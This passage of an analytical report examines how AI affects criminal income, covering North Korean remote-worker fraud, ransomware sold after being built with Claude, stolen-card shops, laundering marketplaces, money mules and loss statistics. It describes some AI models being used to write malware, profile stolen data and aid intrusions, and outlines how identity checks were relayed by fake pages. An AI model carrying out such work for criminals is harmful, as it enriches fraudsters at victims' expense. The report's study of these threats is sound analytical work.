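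Chapman pleaded guilty in February 2025 to conspiracy to commit wire fraud, aggravated identity theft and conspiracy to launder money. In July the court sentenced her to 102 months in prison. It also ordered her to forfeit about $284,556 that she was due to pass on to the North Koreans, and to pay a judgment of $176,850, which Fortune (2025) reports is what she had charged for her help. That charge was about 1% of the scheme's income, though she took much of the legal risk.

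Employers reported much of the workers' income to the tax authorities under the names of the people whose identities had been stolen. According to an earlier Fortune article (2025), this left victims with false tax debts, and one person could not get unemployment benefits because a worker was using their Social Security number.

The search in Chapman's case took place less than a year after ChatGPT's release. Prosecutors described the scheme as lasting for years, so much of it must have run before chatbots could give the workers useful help. The workers kept their own collection of job postings from companies they wanted to join, a task for which later groups sought AI-built tools. AI may have made the fraud easier since then, but North Korean workers were already getting jobs at hundreds of companies without it.

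### The prosecutions that followed

The law firm Crowell & Moring summarises cases that the Justice Department announced in November 2025 against facilitators in the United States and Ukraine. On 13 October 2026 the Justice Department (2026) announced an indictment in Ohio against 14 people. Prosecutors allege that two of the defendants, both Americans, helped workers get remote jobs between 2019 and about July 2025. Ten others are based in China, and the names of the remaining two are under seal.

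The table compares the three sets of cases. Its averages come from simple division. The Ohio figures are allegations that no court had yet tested.

| Case | Employers | Identities stolen or misused | Income | Average per employer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chapman | 311 | 68 | more than $17 million | about $55,000 |
| November 2025 cases | more than 136 | more than 18 | more than $2.2 million | about $16,000 |
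| Ohio indictment | more than 70 | not given | about $3 million | about $43,000 |

The averages are low for this kind of work. The Record's *Arizona woman sentenced to 8.5 years for running North Korean laptop farm* describes the jobs in Chapman's case as six-figure roles. At $100,000 a year, $55,000 is less than seven months' pay. Some workers may have lasted much longer, but many evidently did not keep their jobs for long. AI help with daily work could therefore be worth more to North Korea than help with applications, because a worker who stays for a year instead of six months earns twice as much without needing a new interview or laptop.

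*Two arrested as DOJ takes down laptop farms* (Greig, 2026) reports that prosecutors say a third American, whom they have not charged, ran a shell company that received laptops and laundered the workers' pay. The people in the Ohio case thus appear to have played much the same roles as those in Chapman's, receiving the equipment, providing identity documents, verifying bank accounts and moving the money.

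The Justice Department also announced searches and other action at more than 40 homes in Texas in September 2026, where the FBI seized about 187 laptops and remote-control devices. *DOJ charges 14 over a sprawling North Korean remote work scheme* (Otto, 2026) and the headline of Greig's article both attribute the $3 million to the Texas operation, but the Justice Department gives that figure for the Ohio indictment. The department did not answer Greig's question about whether the indictments and the raids were connected.

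The FBI has noticed that North Korean teams now use more laptop farms with fewer machines in each, so that one raid does less damage. The Texas homes fit this pattern, with fewer than five devices each on average, compared with more than 90 laptops in Chapman's home. With more farms, the scheme now needs more people willing to host laptops.

### Why a wage is different from a ransom

If AI lets a worker do each job in less time, the worker can use the hours saved to hold another job. The extra income is fairly predictable, because an employer pays every month unless it finds a reason to stop. An extortionist who attacks more organisations, by contrast, may earn nothing extra, because most victims refuse to pay.

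Suppose a worker has 60 hours a week and each job takes 30 of them and pays $8,000 a month. The worker can hold two jobs and bring in $16,000. If AI cuts the time to 20 hours per job, the worker can hold three and bring in $24,000. (These numbers are invented.)

AI doesn't remove every limit on how many jobs one worker can hold. Two employers may schedule meetings at the same time, and writing code faster doesn't solve that. Each job also means receiving another laptop and another salary, and may require another identity. Chapman's small fee suggests that facilitators can be cheap to hire, but each new one is another person the police might catch.

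Anthropic thinks each worker can probably now hold several jobs at once that would have been impossible without AI, but it gives no figures for jobs per worker before or after workers began using AI. The 68 identities in the Chapman case covered 311 employers, an average of between four and five per identity. Those jobs may not have overlapped, and several workers could have shared an identity, so this only weakly suggests that holding multiple jobs was common before AI.

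North Korean workers can also take on more jobs by hiring freelancers. The FBI says one reason they hire outside help is to hold more jobs at once. If someone in Pakistan did a job paying $8,000 a month for $2,000, the North Korean worker would keep $6,000 before other costs and could spend the time finding another employer. AI may make cheap labour more useful, since a freelancer with a good coding model can take on harder work.

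Managers want more income. *US sanctions Russians, North Koreans for laundering IT worker earnings* (Greig, 2026) describes a team leader in Russia whose job was to make sure workers met their earnings targets. The same round of US sanctions covered two Russians accused of laundering the workers' cryptocurrency.

The scheme's total income is uncertain. Fortune reports up to $600 million a year, while the US Treasury has estimated nearly $800 million for 2024, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. The two figures may come from different methods, so the difference between them doesn't show growth. The three sets of cases in the table add up to about $22 million over several years, less than 3% of the Treasury's estimate for 2024 alone. Court records therefore show in detail how the scheme works but can't confirm its size.

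### How many cases, and in which countries

CrowdStrike, a security firm, uses the name Famous Chollima for the North Korean group behind much of this activity. CyberScoop reported in August 2025 that CrowdStrike had investigated more than 320 incidents in 12 months in which North Koreans got remote jobs, and that the group's activity had risen by 220%. If the increase applies to those incidents, there were about 100 the year before. CrowdStrike (2026) reported that the group's activity had more than doubled again. The periods probably overlap, so the two increases can't be multiplied to get the total growth.

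By November 2026, one cybersecurity company was finding one or two suspected cases a day, according to Fox News' *North Korea’s fake IT worker scheme takes dangerous turn* (2026). CrowdStrike had earlier investigated just under one a day, but suspected cases are easier to collect than investigated ones. Companies have also learned what to look for, so some of the increase must come from better detection, though the available figures don't show how much.

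Microsoft says it has disrupted thousands of accounts linked to fraudulent workers. The number of workers could be smaller, since one worker may need several email and social media accounts for each persona.

ARY News' *North Korean hackers behind half of US tech cyber intrusions, CrowdStrike reveals* reports that Famous Chollima accounted for 47% of state-backed activity against the technology sector between April 2025 and May 2026. This CrowdStrike figure leaves out ordinary criminals, although the headline gives the impression that North Koreans carry out half of all intrusions at American technology companies. The figure also combines fraudulent workers with people who pose as recruiters.

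CrowdStrike has found Famous Chollima using AI to create personas and a coding assistant to keep jobs. CrowdStrike (2026) also reports in its executive summary that attacks by "AI-enabled adversaries" increased by 89%. As with the withdrawn MIT Sloan figure on ransomware, a group that uses AI may carry out attacks in which AI made no difference. None of these numbers can show how much of the growth in North Korean employment fraud is due to AI.

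The scheme has spread well beyond American employers. The Straits Times' *US, allies issue alert to companies over North Korea IT workers* (2026) reports that the United States and ten Asian and European allies issued the July 2026 alert, which warned that workers were using AI to hide their identities and expand around the world. This seems likely, since a model that can write a convincing British or German résumé makes it easier to apply in more countries. But the workers still need someone to host a laptop wherever the employer expects them to live.

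The workers Chapman helped also tried to get jobs at two American government agencies, mostly without success. In August 2026, the FBI was investigating how a federal agency had hired a North Korean remote worker, according to *US Government Hired a North Korean IT Worker, FBI Investigating* (Alger, 2026). It is unclear whether AI helped this worker get hired.

### Workers who turn to extortion, and fake recruiters

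Some workers also extort their employers. Microsoft (2026) wrote in April that Jasper Sleet's access had in some cases led to data theft and extortion. Some workers who are caught and removed threaten to publish company data unless they receive a large lump sum. Others threaten violence if they aren't paid, and the FBI has found them hiring people in the United States to go to companies or the homes of laptop hosts.

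A worker may have company data without having planned to steal any. According to the FBI, most have to record their screens so that their managers can check their daily work, and the recordings can capture confidential code and documents. Employers who dismiss a worker therefore have to assume that some of their data has already left the company. It is not known how often dismissed workers try extortion or how often employers pay.

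North Korean groups also pose as recruiters. In a campaign known as Contagious Interview, they approach software developers with fake job offers and give them coding tests that contain malware. A North Korean group opened four Claude accounts in October 2024 as part of this campaign, and Anthropic automatically banned two of them. Anthropic suspects that the group wanted help with its malware, its approaches to developers and its fake interviews. This is a guess based on the group's earlier behaviour, because there were no prompts to examine.

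Anthropic presents the ban as a success for automatic detection. The ban did keep the group from using those accounts, but the campaign continued without them. By August 2025 its operators had developed new malware and compromised more than 140 victims, according to outside research that Anthropic cites. In March 2026 Microsoft reported that another North Korean group, Coral Sleet, was using AI coding tools to develop malware, including one of the programs that Anthropic had linked to the campaign.

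## Selling to other criminals and laundering the money

Some criminals sell ransomware or stolen card details to others, who use them to get money from victims. Criminals who extort or defraud victims themselves have to receive the payments and hide where the money came from. AI developers have described several sellers who used AI to build or run their businesses, but have found much less use of AI in money laundering.

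### Ransomware for $400

GTG-5004 is Anthropic's name for the British seller of ransomware built with Claude. The seller had been active on criminal forums since at least January 2025. The ransomware program cost $400, a full kit with a control panel cost $800, and a tool for hiding other programs from antivirus software cost $1,200. The seller also had a program for restoring files after payment. The seller advertised the products as being for education and research only.

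Anthropic has fairly good evidence that Claude made the seller more capable, since the seller seemed unable to build the encryption or fix faults alone, and the software improved in stages as the seller gave Claude more instructions. The evidence of sales is much weaker. Anthropic writes that the seller was "successfully marketing" the packages, but it reproduces only forum posts. It reports no buyers, no income and no victim whose files the ransomware encrypted.

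Ten full kits would bring in $8,000, while the median ransom in Coveware's cases ranged from $150,000 to $400,000 during 2026. This suggests the software is a cheap part of the crime, although the comparison is slightly unfair because the seller can sell the same program many times. The buyer still has to break into an organisation, get it to pay and launder the ransom.

### Selling data, cards and identities

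Password-stealing malware collects the passwords, cookies and browsing data from each computer it infects in a file called a stealer log. Someone with thousands of logs has to work out which victims are worth pursuing. In August 2025 Anthropic described a member of a Russian-language hacking forum who had connected Claude to such logs. Claude sorted the websites that victims visited into types, such as social networks and games, ranked each victim's interests by the number of visits, and built a profile of their habits.

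The forum member showed the system to other members, but Anthropic describes no attack that used one of the profiles. A stolen bank password is valuable without a profile of its owner, and ordinary software can search a log for the names of banks. Profiles would probably help more with scams that need a believable story. Anthropic's entry also contains a sentence about refining "evasion techniques" that appears word for word in its account of an unrelated malware developer, so that sentence is weak evidence of what the forum member did.

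In another August 2025 case, a Spanish speaker used Claude Code to maintain an invitation-only store for stolen payment cards. The store checked whether cards still worked before reselling them, switching automatically between three outside services. Anthropic says this would typically take a team of skilled developers, but it also describes the operator as technically sophisticated, so it's hard to tell how much Claude added. Anthropic gives no figures for cards or customers.

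In 2026, the French-speaking suspected ShinyHunters affiliate who had searched 1.8 million Android apps for passwords and keys also owned a shop that sold stolen card details. Its web address imitated the French national police's, which Anthropic thinks was branding rather than phishing. Customers bought through Telegram. The records on sale combined card details with the cardholder's personal information, and a map showed where victims lived. The platform also let users search several stolen French databases, including one with about 400,000 telecom customers' records, which included bank details.

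This is better evidence than an advertisement, because Anthropic could describe the software and the data behind it, but it doesn't show how many cards the owner sold. The owner thought the shop was worth improving and used a stolen AI key to keep developing it.

Anthropic's August 2025 report also mentions a service for synthetic identities, which are invented people whose details are often a mix of real and false. Nearly all of that entry is copied from the entry on the card store, so it doesn't show that Claude created any identities or that a bank accepted one.

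Advertisements have misled researchers before. In *Is Everything We Know About Password-Stealing Wrong?*, Florêncio and Herley (2011) wrote that they knew of no published account of anyone seeing a completed sale on an underground market. Posting an offer was free, sellers were anonymous and cheating was common, so an advertised price showed only that someone claimed to have the goods and was asking that much for them.

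### Accounts, brokers and laundering networks

Criminals who take bank payments often use money mules, people who receive criminal money in their accounts and pass it on. Some mules know the money is criminal, while others believe they have found a job processing payments.

Cryptocurrency is easier to receive, because anyone can create a wallet without proving who they are. Turning it into ordinary money is harder, because many exchanges check their customers' identities before letting them trade. An over-the-counter broker buys the coins directly from the criminal and pays in cash or by bank transfer, but the criminal has to find a broker who won't ask questions. Laundering networks sell mules, accounts and brokers as a single service.

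Criminals can move stolen money onward within minutes. *PixSim* (2026) simulates fraud on Pix, Brazil's instant-payment system. It uses the structure of a case from the country's central bank, in which the median delay before the first transfer onward was three minutes. Each simulated ring has about a dozen accounts. Six receive victims' payments, a hub mixes the money, and the others pass it along until it leaves the ring.

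Mixing makes it difficult to tell whose money is in a later account, so the simulation has to use a convention to divide any recovered money among the victims. Moving the money quickly also leaves victims little time to complain, and even an accepted claim recovers little if the accounts are already empty. According to *PixSim*, customers contest about 300 of every million Pix payments, and the refund system accepts about 56 of those claims.

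### Automated accounts and captured identity checks

GTG-50020, the Russian-speaking criminal who attacked about thirty AI companies, also used bots to open accounts at cryptocurrency exchanges and online marketplaces. The bots used commercial services to solve CAPTCHAs and automated parts of the identity checks. The criminal stored the verified accounts for later use.

GTG-50020 also captured identity checks that real people had completed. A fake verification page relayed what victims entered to the real service. The victims passed the real check, while the criminal copied their documents and took over the approved session. Software that detects forged documents or imitated faces would not help much, because the documents and faces were real.

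Anthropic does not say how many accounts either method produced, how long they lasted or whether any money passed through them. It says the criminal used captured sessions to get into the services and their data, which is not laundering. Claude's role is also unclear, because bots could fill in forms long before language models existed and Anthropic's description doesn't separate Claude's work from that of ordinary scripts and hired services.

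There is evidence of a market for face imitation, but little evidence of how well it works against identity checks. *US disrupts Xinbi Guarantee marketplace fueling the cyber scam economy* (Reddick, 2026) reports that vendors on Xinbi, a Chinese-language criminal marketplace, sold deepfake technology. Buyers could have used it to deceive scam victims on video calls or to fool a bank. Xinbi had more than 4,600 vendors in September 2026, but Reddick does not say how many sold deepfakes.

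OpenAI's findings on fraudulent job applicants and the July 2026 alert about North Korean workers justify stricter checks, but they don't show how many false accounts criminals have opened using AI or how many of those accounts later received stolen money.

### Why mules limited bank fraud

In *Phishing and Money Mules* (2010), Florêncio and Herley of Microsoft Research argued that criminals already had more bank passwords than they could use, because they lacked mules. This is a reason to doubt that criminals would steal more money if AI helped them steal more passwords.

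Their argument starts from Regulation E, an American rule that limits a consumer's loss from an unauthorised electronic transfer to $50 if the consumer reports it within two days of discovering it. If a password were enough to send money somewhere that nobody could trace or recover it from, any customer could send their savings to a secret account of their own, blame a thief and collect a refund. Banks could not afford refunds on those terms, so such transfers must be hard to make.

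A bank can trace and reverse a transfer that a thief makes with a stolen password. A money mule receives the transfer, keeps a commission and sends the rest to the thief by an irreversible method, such as a cash wire that the mule signs for in person. In Florêncio and Herley's example, the thief takes $9,000 from an account and the mule keeps 10%.

| | Before anyone notices | After the bank reverses the transfer |
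|---|---|---|
| Account holder | −$9,000 | $0 |
| Mule | +$900 | −$8,100 |
| Thief | +$8,100 | +$8,100 |

The thief therefore ends up with the mule's money, or the bank's if the mule can't repay it. The journalist Brian Krebs, who said he had interviewed more than 150 mules, found that most handled only one transfer and were worth slightly less than $10,000 to the gang.

A thief with 10,000 passwords and 100 mules who can each handle one such transfer would get $810,000. Recruiting another 100 mules would double that total, but stealing ten times as many passwords would not change it.

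Florêncio and Herley cite five business thefts, documented by Krebs, in which banks blocked or reversed about $4 million of the $5 million that criminals tried to take. They also cite a Cisco report, which estimated that there could be as many as 10,000 stolen logins for each available money mule.

Phishers' choice of targets in 2007 supports this. PayPal, which made it easy to pay strangers, was the target of 40% of phishing sites. The four largest American financial firms by assets, including Fidelity, together attracted less than 1%. Fidelity's customers logged in with only a username and password, so Florêncio and Herley concluded that phishers avoided it because it was harder to get money out.

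Their evidence from prices is weaker. They note that sellers offered bank logins for no more than about 5% of the money in the accounts, and infer that emptying an account is the valuable part of the work. But this inference relies on the same advertised prices they warn readers not to trust. Their earlier work attributed the low prices to the number of cheats in the market, which would depress prices even if mules were plentiful.

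They also limited their claims to American consumers' bank accounts. Regulation E doesn't protect small businesses, and it covers unauthorised transfers, whereas victims of romance or investment scams usually send the money willingly.

### What cryptocurrency changed

Criminals who are paid in cryptocurrency don't need a mule to make the payment irreversible. Nobody can simply reverse a confirmed Bitcoin payment, and no bank has to refund the sender. When a company pays a ransom in Bitcoin, or a scam victim sends coins to a fake trading platform, the victim bears the loss that would otherwise have fallen on a mule. Criminals who drain bank accounts or divert salaries still need an account to receive the money.

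However, a thief needs the transfer to be untraceable as well as irreversible, and Bitcoin records every transaction in public. To spend the money in ordinary shops, a criminal has to hide its route and find someone to exchange it. Cryptocurrency has therefore weakened the argument about mules more than it has weakened the broader argument about getting paid.

One laundering network can serve many criminals. NewsBTC's *Crypto Laundering Network Linked To Ransomware Gangs Dismantled By Law Enforcement* (2026) reports that Chainalysis found a network called AudiA6 had processed about 10,333 bitcoin since 2021, with customers linked to ransomware. McClallen (2026), in *Feds Bust Alleged Crypto Laundering Ring That Moved Nearly $390 Million*, reports two arrests. Together, the bitcoin and dollar totals imply an average of about $37,700 per bitcoin, which is plausible if the dollar total uses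 prices from when the coins moved. If all of the money had come from ransoms of $1 million each, the network would have laundered nearly 400 ransoms.

*Combating Organized Platform Abuse* (2026) cites earlier research that found similar concentration. Levchenko and colleagues traced purchases advertised in spam email and found that a handful of banks processed the vast majority of the payments. Spammers could replace a website or hosting company much more easily than a bank. Later studies found that elsewhere, too, accounts and web traffic were cheap and plentiful, while ways of getting paid were scarce and slow to expand. The paper uses this pattern to detect fraud, because fraudulent accounts that look unrelated may send their money to the same place.

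### Could AI supply the missing accounts?

A thief can avoid using mules by opening accounts under false names. Florêncio and Herley thought this was too slow and risky to do in large numbers, because American banks required a government identity document and a visit to a branch, which usually had cameras. Many exchanges and banks now open accounts online, so a criminal may only have to deceive software and a remote reviewer. GTG-50020's bots were an attempt to open accounts this way repeatedly.

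The effect on crime depends on how long the accounts last. If each account can receive five transfers before the bank freezes it, a criminal needs 200 accounts for 1,000 thefts. If banks freeze accounts after one transfer, the criminal needs 1,000. Automated sign-ups could supply either number if they are cheap enough, but Anthropic does not report what they cost or how many accounts passed.

Captured identity checks could change the argument more. Florêncio and Herley treated stolen passwords as plentiful and mules as a separate, scarce supply. But a criminal who captures a victim's identity check may get an account that can receive money from other victims. Better phishing would then provide more accounts as well as more passwords, so stealing passwords faster could lead to more money after all. No published case shows this happening on a large scale.

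AI might also help recruit real people as money mules. Mules often believe a false story about a job, and language models are good at writing such stories and answering questions about them. In the nearest documented case, people in the suspected North Korean employment schemes used ChatGPT to write posts seeking laptop hosts and people willing to lend their identities.

A recruited mule has a real identity document, a real face and perhaps a bank account with years of ordinary use, so they are harder to detect than an invented customer, at least until the first illicit transfer. AI-written recruitment may therefore matter more than AI-made identities, but there are no figures on either yet.

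### What happened to Huione and Xinbi

The largest laundering services handle payments and also give criminals a way to trust one another, which they otherwise lack. Florêncio and Herley thought underground markets would stay immature partly because nobody could enforce a contract. On a "guarantee" marketplace, the operator holds the buyer's money until the seller delivers, so buyers and sellers can be strangers, though they all have to trust the operator.

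Huione Group, a financial conglomerate based in Phnom Penh, ran the best-known of these marketplaces alongside payment and cryptocurrency businesses. FinCEN (2025), the US Treasury's financial-crime agency, called the group a critical node for laundering money from North Korean cyber heists and from investment scams in Southeast Asia. In May 2025 the agency proposed a rule to cut Huione off from the American financial system, and it finalized the rule in October.

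The rule targets correspondent accounts, which foreign banks hold at American banks to make dollar payments. American institutions may no longer provide one to Huione and must take reasonable steps to stop Huione from using another foreign bank's account. According to FinCEN's *Imposition of Special Measure Regarding Huione Group* (2025), the rule took effect on 17 November 2025. Money Laundering News' *FinCEN Bars Huione Group from Financial System* (2025) lists a payment company, a cryptocurrency company and a guarantee marketplace among the businesses the rule covers.

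FinCEN later proposed extending the rule to another Cambodian company, H-Pay Service, and to any successor, citing Huione's apparent attempts to avoid being cut off. Antipov (2026) reports in *Аферы на 7 миллиардов долларов и торговля людьми* ("Scams worth $7 billion and human trafficking") that the authorities seized Huione's servers in June 2026. Elliptic (2026), a cryptocurrency-tracing firm whose intelligence the FBI used, put the size of the criminal marketplace and laundering operation at $134 billion.

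Telegram had already removed Huione's marketplace after international pressure. By then the marketplace had handled $31 billion, according to Reddick. That total is much less than Elliptic's, probably because Elliptic counted more of the group's business. Neither total measures what criminals earned, since the same money can pass through a marketplace more than once.

After Huione closed, many of its customers moved to Xinbi, a large rival marketplace that had been operating since 2022. Xinbi has processed at least $24 billion in total, but it's unclear how much of that came after the move.

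Britain then imposed sanctions on Xinbi in March 2026. The U.S. Department of the Treasury followed on 9 September, announcing its sanctions in *Treasury Cracks Down on Transnational Criminal Organization Behind Cyber Scam Operations*. It also sanctioned the developer of Xinbi's payment app and the maker of a messaging app that Xinbi's laundering networks allegedly used. A court authorised the seizure of the Telegram channels where vendors advertised, and the main channel went offline.

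Xinbi's vendors took payment in USDT, a cryptocurrency that the company Tether issues and keeps close to the value of the dollar. Tether can freeze coins, and its cooperation let investigators take control of $52.8 million in 52 wallets. The headline of the U.S. Department of Justice's *Scam Center Strike Force Conducts Seizures of Chinese-Run Illicit Scammer Marketplace* (2026) describes the money as "restrained", which usually means that a court has yet to decide who gets it. The sum is about 0.2% of what Xinbi had processed. But two of the wallets, holding $12 million, had collected payments from vendors, so the freeze also covered some of the marketplace's own income.

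Xinbi told its users that it "strongly condemns Tether's arbitrary freezing of addresses" and would switch to USDD, a similar currency that is harder to seize. Its vendors would have to accept USDD, and buyers would have to obtain it. Tom Robinson, a co-founder of Elliptic, expected Xinbi to try to relaunch but thought the sanctions would make this very difficult.

AI could help Xinbi's operators rebuild their software and answer customers, but it would help less with persuading thousands of criminals to deposit money with an operator who had just lost control of $52.8 million. If these measures are working, launderers should be charging higher commissions than before 2025, because criminals would have fewer services to choose from. The announcements about Huione and Xinbi don't include commission rates.

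## What criminal income figures show about AI's effect

If AI helps criminals make more money, the extra should eventually appear in the yearly totals of what victims lose and pay. Some of those totals have risen a lot since ChatGPT's release in November 2022, but they were already rising, and most weren't designed to measure AI's effect.

### The yearly totals

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) gives the broadest total, the sum of the losses people report to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center. Chainalysis counts cryptocurrency arriving in wallets it has linked to criminals worldwide. *Written Testimony of Jacqueline Burns Koven* (2026) presents the firm's scam figures to the US Senate, and Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low* reports the firm's ransomware figures.

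| Total | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Losses reported to the FBI, all online crime | $16.6 billion | $20.9 billion |
| Losses in complaints that mention AI | not counted | $893 million |
| Cryptocurrency paid to scammers (Chainalysis) | more than $12 billion | at least $14 billion, expected to pass $17 billion |
| Ransomware payments (Chainalysis) | $892 million | $820 million, may pass $900 million |

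Chainalysis raises its totals as it identifies more criminal wallets. It first put ransomware payments for 2024 at $813 million, then revised the figure to $892 million. Payments in 2025 were 8% below the revised figure but about 1% above the original. Infosecurity Magazine's *Ransomware Payments Decline 8% as Attacks Surge 50%* calls 2025 the second consecutive year of decline, but that will be wrong if later revisions raise the 2025 total above $892 million. By either comparison, income was roughly flat while the number of victims rose by half.

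Other counts of ransomware give very different amounts. The FBI recorded only $32 million in losses for 2025, partly because some victims report no amount and others report directly to a local FBI office. A third count, based on reports that financial institutions file with the US Treasury, showed payments rising 77% to $1.1 billion in 2023 and then falling in 2024, according to the Atlanta Fed's *Bank Security Act (BSA) Report for 2024* (2026). None of these counts appears to show a boom caused by AI, but extortionists were only starting to use coding agents in 2025, so the totals for 2026 will be a better test.

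The FBI's overall total for online crime losses has grown quickly, but in percentage terms it grew faster before ChatGPT. Losses rose by 64% in 2021 and 49% in 2022, then by 21%, 33% and 26% in the next three years. The last two increases were the largest in dollars, at more than $4 billion each. AI may have contributed to them, but online crime could evidently grow at these rates without it.

### Complaints that mention AI

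In 2025 the FBI began labelling complaints as "AI related". It applied the label to 22,364 complaints, which accounted for 2.2% of all complaints and 4.3% of losses. A complaint gets the label if it contains any reference to AI, so someone who lost money on a fake "AI trading" platform could qualify even if the scammers never used a model. PYMNTS's headline, *FBI Flags $893 Million in AI-Driven Scams*, therefore overstates what the figures show.

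The label probably misses far more cases than it wrongly includes. AI-related complaints account for only 2% of romance-scam losses, but all 34 scam insiders whom Gressel and colleagues asked about AI said they used ChatGPT in their daily work. Victims can't report AI use they didn't see, such as translation. The FBI draws a similar conclusion about investment scams, where $632 million of more than $8 billion in losses carried the label. Some of those scams may not have used AI, so the gap alone doesn't prove that victims overlooked it, but the interviews make it likely that many victims did.

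The average loss was about $40,000 in complaints that mention AI, compared with $21,000 in all complaints. Much of the difference is because investment scams, which are expensive for victims, make up 71% of the AI-related losses. The average investment scam loss was about $145,000 in complaints that mention AI and $118,000 in all investment complaints, while the average romance scam loss was lower in complaints that mention AI, at $30,000 compared with $40,000 in all romance scam complaints.

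### Do scammers who buy AI earn more?

The most striking income figures come from Chainalysis's comparison of scams with and without links to AI vendors.

| | Linked to an AI vendor | No visible link | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average income per operation | $3.2 million | $719,000 | 4.5 |
| Median daily income | $4,838 | $518 | 9.3 |
| Average transfers per day | 35.1 | 3.89 | 9.0 |

Chainalysis counts a scam as linked to AI if the scammer's wallet sends cryptocurrency to a known seller of face-swapping software, deepfakes or language models. Many of these sellers are Chinese and trade on Telegram. A scammer who uses the free version of ChatGPT, or pays for a subscription by card, is counted as unlinked. The comparison is therefore between customers of certain vendors and all other scammers, including many who use AI.

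Larger operations may buy more tools. They also make more payments, which gives Chainalysis more chances to spot one to an AI vendor. Burns Koven gives good evidence for this objection in the same testimony. Scams that bought phishing kits were 688 times "more effective in dollar terms" than regular scams, and those that bought social media accounts in bulk were 238 times more effective. If these ratios measured the effect of each purchase, buying a batch of social media accounts would help a scammer about 50 times as much as buying AI. It's much more likely that big, professional operations buy all of these things.

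Burns Koven infers that AI helps scammers manage more victims and makes the larger scams more persuasive. The figures give little support to the second claim. Dividing daily income by daily transfers gives about $138 per transfer for the linked scams and $133 for the rest, so the linked scams seem to have received many more payments of about the same size. This estimate is rough because the incomes are medians and the transfers are averages. The Next Web's *Crypto impersonation scams grew 1,400% as AI supercharged fraud* describes the same operation reaching more people and "converting more of them". But Chainalysis compared different operations and gave no figures for how many of the people contacted went on to pay.

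Jakobson reports in *AI-Enabled Crypto Scams Explode 200% in a Year* that, according to Chainalysis, 60% of the money entering known scam wallets went to scammers who use AI, up from just over 20% in 2024. If 60% held for all of 2025 and the year's total reaches $17 billion, scammers without AI received about $6.8 billion, compared with more than $9 billion the year before. Much of the apparent growth in AI-enabled scams would then come from existing scammers adopting AI, or from Chainalysis getting better at recognising those who had. Total scam income has grown more slowly. Scammers received over $12 billion in each of the past five years, so $17 billion would be at most about 40% more than in any of them.

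### What breach and forum data add

Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) announced the company's latest annual study of data breaches. The study's best-known finding is that 31% of breaches began with a software flaw. Some headlines have misreported this figure as the share involving AI.

The study's section on AI-assisted attackers covers 793 Claude users whom Anthropic had sanctioned, according to the blogger jcmunera. It does not independently confirm Anthropic's study of 832 banned accounts, because Anthropic says it published some of that study's results through Verizon. The analyst firm theCUBE Research reports that fewer than 2.5% of the section's observations of AI-assisted malware development involved less common techniques with few earlier examples, so attackers were mostly using AI to build familiar kinds of malware.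 Building it faster could still raise their income, but the sample can't show whether it did.

Criminal forums provide evidence about people whom no AI company has caught. Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues (2026), in *All the Pieces Matter!*, collected about 373,000 posts and comments from nine fraud-related communities on Dread, a large English-language darknet forum. They sorted the communities into six stages, from technical skills to laundering, and searched for 32 AI-related terms.

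Only 0.30% of the forum's posts and comments mentioned AI. Of those 1,102 mentions, 682 were in the hacking community. The banking and laundering communities, which deal most directly with money, had three and five respectively. At the forum's average rate, the laundering community would have had about 33 mentions. Its first came in February 2025, more than two years after ChatGPT's release. Laundering posts also drew more replies than any others, so members clearly had problems to discuss, but they hardly ever discussed AI as a solution.

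Sundriyal and colleagues measured discussion of AI, so their low total is weak evidence of how many fraudsters use it. Someone who has ChatGPT polish a message has no reason to announce it, and workers in Chinese-run scam compounds are unlikely to discuss their methods on an English-language forum. The search terms also omitted DeepSeek and "AI" by itself. The differences between communities are more informative because the researchers used the same search terms for all of them.

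Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, studied a much larger collection of forums. They found 97,895 discussion threads from November 2022 to December 2025 that matched AI-related keywords, and closely analysed about 3,200. They saw little sign that AI had disrupted the technical side of cybercrime or helped beginners do things they had lacked the skill to do. Beginners found ready-made scripts more useful than AI. People who could already program used AI to check errors and write routine code. AI had its greatest effect where criminals already relied on automation, such as manipulating search results and running social media bots, and in some romance scams.

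This is hard to reconcile with the OALABS logs, in which an apparently unskilled attacker used agents to break into 14 companies. Such attackers may be rare. Timing may also explain the difference, since most of the threads predate the agents used in the biggest cases of 2026. Hughes and colleagues later added threads up to July 2026 and saw discussion of Claude rise rapidly early that year. They focused on the online underground rather than organised crime groups, so their findings don't cover much of the scam industry behind the billions in Chainalysis's figures.

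### The bottleneck calculation

Even very fast AI can raise a criminal's output only so far if people still have to do part of the work. Suppose AI makes a share *s* of the labour *k* times faster and leaves the rest unchanged. Then

output per person, compared with before = 1 / ((1 − *s*) + *s*/*k*)

Computer engineers know this as Amdahl's law. In the Myanmar scam division that Gressel and colleagues described, 87% of staff worked on contact and trust-building, which can serve as a rough estimate of *s*, those tasks' share of the labour.

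| How much faster AI makes the 87% | Output per person, compared with before |
|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.8 |
| 10 times | 4.6 |
| 100 times | 7.2 |
| No time needed at all | 7.7 |

Output can increase by a factor of at most 1/0.13, or about 7.7, however fast the AI is. More than half of the possible gain comes from the first tenfold speed-up. Increasing the AI's speed-up from 10 to 100 times raises output by only about 56%.

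Automating one more human task raises the ceiling much more. Suppose the other 13% consists of 5% closing the sale, 4% laundering and 4% management (an invented split). If AI also takes over closing, *s* rises to 92% and the ceiling to 12.5. If it then takes over laundering, the ceiling doubles to 25. Automating a task of a given size raises the ceiling more when less human work is left. A report that AI has automated a small step that was hard to automate, such as live video calls, could therefore be more important than a report of another million messages.

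The formula is easy to misuse because it concerns labour, not money. In the 300-person division, 87% is 261 people. If AI did all their work, the remaining 39 could run the same scam, and output per person would rise by a factor of 7.7. For the whole division to produce 7.7 times as much, the 261 would have to become closers, launderers and managers, or the syndicate would have to hire other people for those jobs. A syndicate that hired enough skilled people could grow by more than that, so 7.7 isn't a limit on the total amount of crime.

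Wages change the result too, because skilled staff probably cost more than trafficked workers who text strangers. If the 13% received 40% of the pay, free AI could cut the wage bill by at most 60%, so output per dollar of wages would rise by a factor of 2.5 at most. AI costs money, which lowers that limit further.

Another complication is that a victim may take three weeks to trust a persona, and AI that answers in a second doesn't necessarily shorten that time. A worker can talk to other victims in the meantime, so the wait takes little labour, but it delays the income. Waiting can also make *s* look too large. If texters spend half their shifts waiting for replies, faster writing speeds up only the other half, unless they can fill the gaps with more victims.

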